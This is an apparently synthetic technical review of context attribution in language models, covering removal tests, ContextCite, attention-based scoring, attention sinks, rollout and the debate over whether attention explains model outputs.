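# Attributing generated text to context passages with attention weights and gradients

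## Measuring how a passage influences a generated answer

Context attribution identifies which parts of a supplied text led a language model to write what it wrote. It comes up most often in retrieval-augmented generation, which many AI search tools use. In these systems, a search component fetches documents, software adds them to the prompt with the user's question, and the model answers from them. A reader may want to know which document an answer came from, and an engineer may want the same information to trace an error or investigate a suspicion that someone planted an instruction in a web page.

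The direct way to measure a passage's influence on an answer is to remove the passage, run the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. A passage can be any unit of the context that receives a score, such as a document, a paragraph, a sentence or sometimes a single token. Removal is slow, so researchers have looked for faster signals inside the model, chiefly attention weights and gradients. They still judge those signals by how well they predict the results of removal, so the details of the removal test matter.

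### How the documents reach the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. For a context C, a query Q and an answer R made of tokens r₁ to rₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

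Most measurements use log-probabilities because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. To study a single sentence of the answer, one sums over only that sentence's tokens and treats everything the model wrote earlier as given.

Information travels from the documents to the answer through attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design on which today's language models build. A transformer holds a vector for every token and revises these vectors in a stack of layers, and in each layer several attention heads work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to and including i, divides by the square root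 of the key's length d, and puts the results through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

If the scaled products for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the head mixes the three value vectors in those proportions. Later tokens get a weight of zero, so the documents can affect the answer but the answer cannot affect how the model encodes them. The layer then joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix and passes the result on.

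An attention weight is the share of one value vector in one head's output at one layer. The effect of that share on the word the model produces depends on what the value vector contains and what later layers do with it. The weight is therefore a candidate measure of influence that needs testing.

### Influence, support and faithfulness

A passage supports a statement if the statement follows from it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call the search for such passages corroborative attribution. It needs no access to the model, because a person or a classifier only compares the passage with the statement. The verdict would be the same if another model had written the statement.

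Contributive attribution concerns which sources caused a model's output. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data by asking how the output would differ if the model had trained without a given source. For prompts, they suggested asking what the model would have written if the source had not been in the context. A passage's influence is the change in the probability of the generated text when the passage is removed from the context.

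A document can easily support an answer without influencing it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany and the context includes a document stating that it is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer. But the model very likely learned the fact in training and would have given the same answer from an empty context, in which case removing the document changes almost nothing. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call such a citation post-rationalised, meaning that the model answers from knowledge in its weights and then finds a document to match. They consider a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and has a causal effect on it.

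A passage can also influence a statement without supporting it. As Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite*, a model may misread a sentence in the context and write something false. The context doesn't support the false statement, but someone debugging the system would want to see the sentence that caused it.

Wallat and colleagues estimated that up to 57% of citations in their experiments were post-rationalised. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, left the original source in place and asked again. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set drawn from web pages. The model and the scoring rule both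 differ from the earlier study, so the gap between 57% and 15% is hard to interpret. The test measures how often planted words move a citation, which may differ from the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use.

Faithfulness has a broader meaning in research on explanations, where it contrasts with plausibility. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would have no connection to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot test faithfulness.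 They also reject human-marked evidence as a test because it reflects what the model should have used.

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so the remaining tests are indirect, and each relies on its own assumptions about that reasoning. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the validation of such tests as an open problem. Removing passages is the usual test for context attribution because it at least ties the score to something measurable.

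### Removing passages

An ablation removes or masks part of the context and measures the change in the model's output. Split the context into d passages, and describe an ablation by a vector v of d zeros and ones, with a zero for each passage to remove. The quantity of interest is

$$f(v) = p(R \mid \text{Ablate}(C, v), Q)$$

the probability of the original answer given the reduced context. The model rescores the old answer instead of writing a new one. This takes one forward pass, a single run of the text through the network, because every token of the answer is already in hand.

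Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text, which can change the meaning of what remains. In their example, the context says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead leaves the text in place and masks it, so that no attention head in any layer can attend to it.

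The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each passage in turn and measures how much the answer's log-probability falls. It needs one model pass per passage. If each passage is one sentence, the average number of passages in the question-answering contexts that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ranged from 36 in one dataset to 166 in another, where the longest context had 872.

Leave-one-out also fails on repeated facts. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and the answer has a probability of 0.8 if either is present and 0.1 if both are removed. Removing only one document leaves the probability at 0.8, so both score zero, even though the answer's probability depends on having at least one of them.

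ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, removes many passages at once:

1. Draw a set of random ablations, keeping or dropping each passage with probability one half.
2. For each ablation, compute f(v) and convert it to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, whereas logits run over all numbers, which suits a linear model better.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from v. The fitting procedure is LASSO, a regression with a penalty on the size of the weights that drives most of them to zero.
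4. Use the weight of each passage as its score.

The penalty reflects the observation that few sentences matter to any one statement, even in a long context. It also keeps the number of passes low. By a known result on sparse regression, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of passages that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of passages. For one question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

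This approach does better than leave-one-out on the two documents that repeat a fact. The logit is 1.39 when the probability is 0.8 and −2.20 when it is 0.1. An ordinary linear fit over the four possible ablations gives each document a score of 1.79, so both get credit. But the fitted model predicts a probability of 0.62 with one document present, when the true probability is 0.8. Linear models rest on the assumption that contributions add up, which fails for duplicates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name this as a likely failure and suggest holding back a few ablations to check the fit. Jacovi and Goldberg had already identified the same assumption of independent contributions behind removal tests in general, and declined to endorse it.

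In tests on question answering and summarisation, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and average attention. Average attention came close to ContextCite on one model but did poorly on another.

### Grading the scores

Any method that assigns scores to passages, however it gets them, can face the same examination. The top-k drop is the fall in log-probability when the k highest-scored passages disappear. For a method τ,

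$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop}(\tau) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid \text{Ablate}(C, v_{\text{top-}k}), Q)$$

Suppose a context has three passages, A, B and C, and the model gives an answer a probability of 0.8. Removing A lowers the probability to 0.1, so a method that ranks A first gets a top-1 drop of log 0.8 − log 0.1 = log 8, or 2.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Removing C, a mild distraction, raises the probability to 0.82, so a method that ranks C first gets −0.02. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so long answers tend to produce larger drops, and comparisons between methods are meaningful only on the same answers.

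The top-k drop ignores everything below the top k. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, covers the full set of scores. One draws m random ablations, predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the passages it keeps, and computes the Spearman rank correlation ρ between predictions and measurements:

$$\text{LDS}(\tau) = \rho\big(\{f(v_1), \ldots, f(v_m)\},\ \{\tau \cdot v_1, \ldots, \tau \cdot v_m\}\big)$$

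Suppose the method gives A a score of 2.0, B 0.5 and C 0.1, and five random ablations turn out as follows.

| Passages kept | Sum of scores | Measured probability | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2.5 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 2.1 | 0.60 | 2 | 3 |
| A | 2.0 | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| B, C | 0.6 | 0.10 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.12 | 5 | 4 |

Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences sum to 4, and Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. The whole error comes from C, because its score is slightly positive but its effect is slightly negative. Changing its score to −0.1 raises the LDS to 1, while the top-1 drop stays at 2.08. Swapping the original scores of A and C lowers the LDS to −0.5. Attention weights are never negative, so a plain average of them could not mark C as a distraction.

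In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) measured an LDS of 0.97 for ContextCite with LLaMA 3 8B on questions about Wikipedia articles, and 0.87 on questions that require combining several documents. AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, reached 0.88 and 0.76. LDS somewhat favours ContextCite, because ContextCite fits a linear model to random ablations and LDS tests how well a linear sum predicts random ablations. Trinh and colleagues note that the top-1 drop favours leave-one-out in the same way.

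Both measures also have a more basic limit, which comes from relying on removal. When a fact is already in the model's weights, the passage that states it scores low however well it supports the answer. Trinh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on cybersecurity documents and scoring passages before and after. Scores from the three methods that rely on the answer's log-probability shifted downwards after fine-tuning. They then tried to use the scores to distinguish passages with learned content from those with new content. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

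Some researchers call attribution scores unfaithful when they are low for a passage that supports the answer. That seems too harsh if the aim is to measure influence, because a passage the model doesn't need has less effect on what it writes and should score lower. But a low score doesn't prove that a passage is irrelevant, since the model may already have known its contents. Only a separate check of whether the passage supports the answer can distinguish these two cases.

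A passage can also influence a later part of the answer through an earlier part. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement follows from the first. Because the test holds the first statement fixed, removing the passage with the birth date may have no visible effect on the age.

### The cost of removal

The scores from an ablation method apply to only one answer. A new question, or a new answer to the same question, requires a new set of ablations and a new fit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues put the computation needed for ContextCite at 32 times that of generating the answer. Every pass has to process the context again. Leave-one-out processes all but one passage, ContextCite processes about half of the text on average when it deletes at random, and masking instead of deleting keeps the full length. Long contexts make this worse because the computation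 in an attention layer grows with the square of the number of tokens.

Some of this extra computation is tolerable because the passes can run in parallel, one set of ablations covers every sentence of the same answer, and users can request attribution only for answers that look doubtful. Attaching scores to every answer would still multiply a search service's computing bill many times over.

Attention weights already exist once the model has produced its answer, though some fast implementations discard them and have to recompute them. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass, which requires more compute than a forward pass but far less than 32 forward passes. The MIRAGE method builds on such gradients. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, runs its ablations only during training and then scores new answers from attention weights alone.

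## Averaging attention weights over heads and layers

Attention weights take the least computation to obtain of any internal signal, and the simplest way to use them is to average them. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer computes 1,024 weights for every pair of an answer token and a context token. Average attention combines these weights into one score per passage and counts every head equally.

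### From weights to passage scores

The computation has five steps:

1. Run the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one forward pass.
2. For each answer token, read the attention weights on the context tokens. The model predicts a token while it processes the one before, so the relevant weights sit one position earlier.
3. Average the weights over all heads in all layers.
4. Average over the answer tokens.
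5. Add up the results for the tokens in each passage.

With L layers, H heads per layer and n answer tokens, the score of a passage s is

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{nLH} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in s} a_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

where the last term is the weight that head h in layer ℓ puts on context token j when the model predicts answer token i. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues add over the answer tokens instead of averaging. That multiplies every passage's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

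The choice between adding and averaging in step 5 changes the ranking. Suppose a 10-token passage and a 100-token passage each receive 0.10 of the attention. Adding gives both a score of 0.10, but averaging gives the short passage 0.010 per token and the long one 0.001.

The sum fits the removal test better, because removal takes out the whole passage and the LDS adds scores. But the sum favours long passages. If a model gives each token of irrelevant text 0.0005 of its attention, a 400-token passage gets a total of 0.20 and outranks both passages in the example. The mean instead gives a low score to a long report with one decisive sentence. Cutting the context into passages of similar length avoids most of the problem.

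### Attention sinks

In many language models, the first token of the prompt is an attention sink, meaning it receives far more attention than its content could justify. The usual explanation, given in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), is that softmax weights must sum to one. When nothing in the context matches a head's query, the head must still distribute a full unit of weight, and in trained models much of it goes to the first token.

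The first token is often a special marker that belongs to no passage, so its weight doesn't inflate any passage's score. Attention sinks inside a passage, however, can inflate its score. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces malicious instructions in a model's context, found that averaged attention within a text concentrates on a few tokens such as full stops. A passage of many short sentences could therefore score higher than one with the same content in a single long sentence.

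*AttnTrace* keeps the attention weights on sink tokens, such as punctuation, and drops the others, which seemed noisier. This may work because a full stop comes after the whole sentence, so its vector can hold a summary of what precedes it.

Whole heads can also act as sinks. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examined one layer of a model that had to find a relevant document among N documents. Six heads carried the retrieval signal. Six others gave the relevant document 1/N of their attention at every N, as they would if its content made no difference. The analysis excludes those six because they would have hidden most of the fall in attention as N grew, but an average over all heads includes them.

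*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses a simple correction for attention sinks at the start of a text, though it uses attention to weight tokens during training, not to attribute answers. It resets the first few tokens to the average weight and rescales the rest. For example, if the first of ten tokens has a weight of 0.55 and the others have 0.05 each, all ten end up at 0.10. The correction does not address sinks later in the text.

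Rescaling each head separately can also distort passage scores. A head that puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token has only 0.05 left for the documents, so it adds little to any passage's score in a plain average. Rescaling its document weights to sum to one would multiply them by twenty, and the head would then count as much as one that attends to the evidence.

### Large weights on small vectors

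A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing. Attention sinks are the standard example. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token's value vector is close to zero, so a head can place excess weight on that token with little effect on the output.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*, proposed to measure the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone:

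$$\text{contribution}_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$$

Here f(xⱼ) is the value vector of token j after the head's share of the layer's output matrix has transformed it. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.90 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while a word in a document has a weight of 0.08 and a transformed vector of length 5. The sink's weight is more than ten times the word's, but its contribution is only 0.09, compared with 0.40 for the word. Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, an older language model, where special marker tokens had large weights but contributed little.

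The correction still leaves out direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, and a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the next word. The length shows how much a token adds to one layer's output. This is a better measure of the token's influence than the attention weight, but it doesn't directly measure the token's effect on the probability of the answer.

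### Information that has already moved

Another difficulty is that a token's vector represents different things in different layers. In the first layer, it represents the token and its position. By layer 20, it has taken in information from many earlier tokens, so attention to position j may retrieve information that came from another position.

If the information stays within a passage, the passage's total is unaffected. But tokens in the third document can attend to the first, so an answer token that attends to the third document may pick up a fact from the first, and the third is wrongly credited. A similar problem occurs when the question follows the documents in the prompt. The question's tokens can gather the relevant fact in the lower layers, and the answer tokens can take it from there in the higher layers. Average attention would then credit the question and give the document little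 or no credit.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to follow information through the layers. The first, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices together. Let Aℓ be the matrix of attention weights in layer ℓ, averaged over heads, and let I be the identity matrix. Then

$$\tilde{A}_\ell = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I\right) \tilde{A}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \tilde{A}_0 = I$$

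The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which preserves a token's earlier information by adding each layer's input to its output. The entry in row i and column j of the final matrix estimates the share of the information at position i that comes from input token j.

For example, a two-layer model might read a document token D and a question token Q, followed by an answer position P. In layer 1, Q puts 0.8 of its attention on D and 0.2 on itself, and P attends only to itself. In layer 2, P puts 0.9 on Q and 0.1 on itself. P never attends to D, so average attention gives D a score of zero. Rollout halves the attention weights to account for the residual connection, so D makes up 0.4 of Q after layer 1, and Q makes up 0.45 of P in layer 2. D's score is therefore 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18.

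The second method, attention flow, treats the same weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from the answer position to an input token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the pipes have capacities of 0.45 and 0.40, so D scores 0.40. Attention flow needs a separate maximum-flow calculation for each pair of tokens, which makes it impractical for long contexts.

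Both methods assume that attention weights measure how much information moves, that all heads in a layer matter equally, that the residual connection always carries half the information, and that contributions never cancel. They also leave out the parts of each layer that process a token's vector without attention.

Sinks make rollout much worse in models that read from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every other token puts half of its averaged attention on the first token in each of 32 layers, each layer moves a quarter of the remaining share there. All the other tokens together keep 0.75³², or about 0.01%, and rollout would rank the passages by their portions of that.

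### How the average compares with removal

In the ContextCite tests, average attention came close to ablation with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested both models on the same tasks, using up to 1,000 examples each of questions about single Wikipedia articles, questions that need several documents, and summaries of news stories.

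In further tests that added Mistral-7B and two more datasets, ContextCite with 32 ablations beat both average attention and rollout throughout. Rollout, which follows information through the layers, did worse than the plain average.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer versions of two of these models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, on 400 examples from each of four datasets. Average attention again did badly on the Phi model. In one example, the question was about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. A head in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini attended to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the distances of the three field goals, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to unrelated parts of the text. Averaging over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

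So a model can contain the useful signal even when the average fails. The average failed on two successive Phi models, which also suggests a lasting property of that family, though neither study identifies it. Anyone using average attention with a new model should first run ablations on a sample of answers, because it isn't possible to tell from the attention weights alone whether the average works.

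### Using one layer and the rest of the sentence

Two methods from 2025 still treat heads or layers equally but change what they average. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) averages the heads of a single layer just above the middle of the model and keeps only the two highest-weighted tokens for each answer token. To remove sinks, it discards selected tokens that are isolated from the others. It then selects the passage with the highest total as the source.

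The method also addresses a problem with word order. Suppose one document covers a company's 2012 earnings and another covers 2013, and the model writes that the company earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively. The model processes the word "one" before it reaches "2012", so its attention at "one" may not identify the right document. A dependency parser, a program that works out the grammatical links between words, finds the nearest verb, "earned", and the words that depend on it. Rules then remove the parts that belong to the other fact, here "two million dollars" and "2013". The method adds the attention scores of the remaining words to the score for "one".

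Ding and colleagues tested this on two datasets in which people had marked the source of each part of an answer. They also had models write new answers and measured how much the log-probability of a phrase fell when they removed the top passage. The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen2 7B. Hidden-state similarity compares the model's internal vectors for the answer and the context, and contrastive saliency is a gradient method.

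| Method | Correct source, QuoteSum | Correct source, VERI-GRAN | Drop, QuoteSum | Drop, VERI-GRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, phrase alone | 79.4% | 70.9% | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Attention with parsing | 93.3% | 84.6% | 6.17 | 3.48 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 80.4% | 67.1% | 5.85 | 3.47 |
| Contrastive saliency | 71.3% | 64.5% | 5.70 | 3.47 |

A random passage gave drops of 0.81 and 0.13, and an exhaustive search for the most influential passage gave 6.41 and 4.03. Attention with parsing therefore came close to the maximum on QuoteSum. On VERI-GRAN, it beat the other two methods by only 0.01.

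The parser accounts for only part of the gain in accuracy. When Ding and colleagues used the whole sentence instead of the parsed fact, accuracy was already 92.5% on QuoteSum and 79.9% on VERI-GRAN. On QuoteSum, most of the gain came from using text beyond the phrase.

Contrastive saliency agreed with the human labels less often than attention on the phrase alone did, but the passages it identified had much more influence on the model's answers. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human-marked evidence to test faithfulness.

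The setting also made attribution easier. The phrases in these datasets mostly repeat the documents word for word, and for the removal test Ding and colleagues selected words whose prediction depended on the context. In such cases, the passage that supports a phrase is usually the one that influenced it. Attribution would be harder for answers that paraphrase the documents or draw on knowledge stored in the model's weights.

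For whole sentences, the version without parsing produced slightly better citations than the model wrote itself. With Qwen2, the combined score for citation precision and recall, which measures how well the cited passages support the text, rose from 55.3 to 56.1 on one dataset and from 30.6 to 33.6 on another.

### Multiplying across layers

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, keep all the layers but replace the average with a product. Their method, MACS, looks for context tokens that receive strong attention in every layer. For each context token j and layer ℓ, it takes the largest weight over the heads, mixes it with a constant, and multiplies the results across layers:

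$$C_j = \prod_{\ell} \left( \alpha \max_h a_j^{(\ell,h)} + (1 - \alpha) \right), \qquad \alpha = 0.8$$

The constant prevents a single layer with no attention from reducing the score to zero. Before this step, MACS spreads the attention given to earlier answer tokens evenly over the input.

In a model with three layers, a token with a maximum weight of 0.3 in each layer has the same average as a token with 0.9 in the first layer and zero in the others. MACS gives the first token 0.44³ = 0.085 and the second 0.92 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.037, so steady attention scores higher than a single peak.

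Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama 3.1-8B on 350 questions whose answers appear in the context. They first measured how well each method ranked the tokens of the correct answer above the rest, where a perfect ranking scores 1. MACS scored 0.60, rollout scored 0.15 and randomly assigned scores got 0.11. AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network and needs more computation, scored 0.57. They then masked up to 20% of the context tokens and compared the damage from masking the highest-scored tokens first with that from masking the lowest-scored first. The difference, measured by overlap with the original answer, was 0.315 for MACS, 0.323 for AttnLRP and 0.082 for rollout, with margins of about 0.02.

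In these results, MACS beats rollout, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already found weaker than the plain average. Lan and colleagues didn't compare MACS with average attention, so how much it improves on that baseline is unknown. Replacing the maximum over heads with a mean lowered the ranking score only from 0.60 to 0.57, which suggests that strong individual heads are not the main reason for the result.

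There are other reasons for caution. The contexts averaged 169 tokens, far fewer than a set of retrieved documents usually contains. For the ranking test, Lan and colleagues computed scores at every step of the answer and reported the best step, which one can identify only by knowing the correct answer. In 98% of cases, that step came before the model began to write the answer itself. A sink also receives strong attention in layer after layer, which is the pattern that MACS scores highly. The ranking test excluded special tokens and the instructions, so a sink at the start of the prompt could not affect the result.

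### Storing and recomputing the weights

All of these methods need the attention weights, but FlashAttention, a widely used way to compute attention, works through the tokens in blocks and never stores the full matrix. The memory needed explains why. With 32 layers, 32 heads, 500 answer tokens, 100,000 context tokens and two bytes per weight, the attention from the answer to the context takes

$$32 \times 32 \times 500 \times 100{,}000 \times 2 \approx 102 \text{ billion bytes}$$

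or 102 GB, more than many GPUs hold. But passage scores don't require every weight at once. If the software adds up the weights within each of 100 passages as it goes, it has to keep only about 102 MB. Averaging over the answer tokens as well reduces this to about 0.2 MB, with a separate value for every head.

The weights are also quick to recompute, because only the answer tokens need queries. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues recomputed them from Llama-3.1-8B's stored vectors in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, attribution took less than half as long as one forward pass and less than an eighth as long as one backward pass.

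Ding and colleagues reduce computation further by using only one layer. They run the text through the model with FlashAttention, stop just before the chosen layer, and compute only that layer's attention weights from the answer to the prompt. On QuoteSum, this took 23 milliseconds per phrase, compared with 142 for a standard implementation of the same method and 2,922 for contrastive saliency.

MACS can run during generation because each new token needs only its own row of attention weights. In a summarisation test with inputs of up to 3,936 tokens, Lan and colleagues found that it raised peak memory from 16.1 to 18.0 GB and cut speed from 7.5 to 5.7 tokens per second. Rollout also needs the attention weights between all pairs of context tokens. It used 42.6 GB on average on the inputs it could finish and ran out of memory on others. For 100,000 tokens, a single layer's attention matrix would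 take 20 GB even after averaging over heads.

Companies that offer models only through an interface usually don't release attention weights. Ding and colleagues suggest running the finished answer through an open model and using that model's attention. When Llama2 7B scored answers that Qwen2 7B had written for QuoteSum, the drop in Qwen2's log-probability was 6.18, compared with 6.17 when Qwen2 scored its own. The substitute worked as well as the original, probably because both models can match copied words to their source. If the original model had already learned a claim in training, the substitute's attention could point to a passage that had no effect on the answer.

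## The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about whether attention explains a model's output before they used it to trace answers to documents. The dispute began in 2019 with small text classifiers, and papers on large language models still cite it as a reason to distrust attention weights. Part of the trouble is the word "explanation", which can stand for at least three claims about attention weights:

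- **Uniqueness:** the model could not have produced the same output with very different weights.
- **Plausibility:** people who see the weights find them a convincing account of the output.
- **Prediction:** the weights predict how much the output changes when someone removes part of the input.

Context attribution needs only the claim about prediction. Some of the best-known evidence against attention concerns the other two.

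### Agreement with other measures

Most of the early experiments used recurrent classifiers. A BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, turns each word t into a vector hₜ. A single attention layer then gives the words weights αₜ that sum to one, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of the vectors. For a yes-or-no task,

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

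where θ is a learned vector and σ maps any number to a probability. With one weight per word, it is easy to colour the text by weight and read the result as an explanation.

Jain and Wallace tested this reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions about news stories. They reasoned that attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, so they compared them with the gradient of the output with respect to the word and with leave-one-out on single words. They measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.44 means two rankings put 72% of word pairs in the same order.

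| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb), negative | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Baseball or hockey posts, baseball | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes records, positive | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Questions on CNN stories | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

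The last column comes from a simpler model that computes each word's vector from that word alone. Its values are high partly because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they took gradients. In this model, that makes a word's gradient equal to its attention weight times a factor that depends on the word. In the BiLSTM, changing one word also changes the vectors of the words around it, which weakens the link between gradients and attention weights.

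Leave-one-out is a removal test, so the middle column is evidence against the claim about prediction. But τ gives every pair of words the same weight. Most of the 179 words in an average IMDb review probably have almost no effect, and their order is close to random. A method that found the few decisive words could get a low τ but would score well on the top-k drop.

Jain and Wallace warned against treating gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and admitted that there is no agreed threshold for a good correlation. *Order in the Court* (2021) objected to the whole approach because explanation methods often disagree with one another, so attention's disagreement with any one of them is weak evidence about attention. This objection is strong against the comparison with gradients, but weaker against leave-one-out if the aim is to predict the effect of removing part of the input, since leave-one-out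 measures that effect directly.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's better-known argument is that attention weights are not a unique explanation of a model's output, because different weights can produce nearly the same output. They took a trained model, kept its word vectors and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and another set highlighted "was", but the model's output stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

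To find alternative attention weights, Jain and Wallace searched for those that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69. For many examples, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words identify the disease in these records, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

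The formula above shows how this can happen. Each word contributes a score θ · hₜ, and the model averages the scores using the attention weights. Suppose three words have scores of −4.6, −4.6 and 2. Weights of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) both give a prediction of 0.01. Neighbouring words can easily have similar scores in a BiLSTM because the network carries information between them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that "existence does not entail exclusivity". Attention offers one explanation of an output, and a second explanation doesn't make it false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each example, and that no trained model had produced those weights. Jain and Wallace's success was unsurprising because they could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output number.

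They proposed four tests, using the yes-or-no tasks. In the simplest, they fixed all attention weights at the same value and retrained the model. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports posts. Because learned attention weights barely improved the score on the sports posts, that dataset is a poor test of whether attention explains a model's predictions. It had produced some of the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's table.

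In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary from this change alone. The copies attended to much the same words in short film reviews, but their weights differed widely on medical records without diabetes. This makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less striking.

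They then gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On IMDb, this network scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights it learned and 0.905 with weights from the BiLSTM. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task.

Finally, they trained a single adversarial model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On IMDb, one such model reached an average attention divergence of 0.615 and an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. When they gave this model's attention weights to the simpler network, the network's score dropped to 0.700, well below its score with uniform weights.

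Wiegreffe and Pinter took the drop as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful that an adversary can't easily imitate. That seems right, but the adversary predicted as well as the original while attending to words that are of little use on their own, because the BiLSTM had already moved information to those positions. A large weight on a position therefore doesn't show that the model used the word there.

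The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace conceded that several explanations may be valid and that the attention layer might never produce their alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that adversarial models exist, and that this should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. They defended attention as a source of plausible explanations, whose plausibility would need to be tested with human readers.

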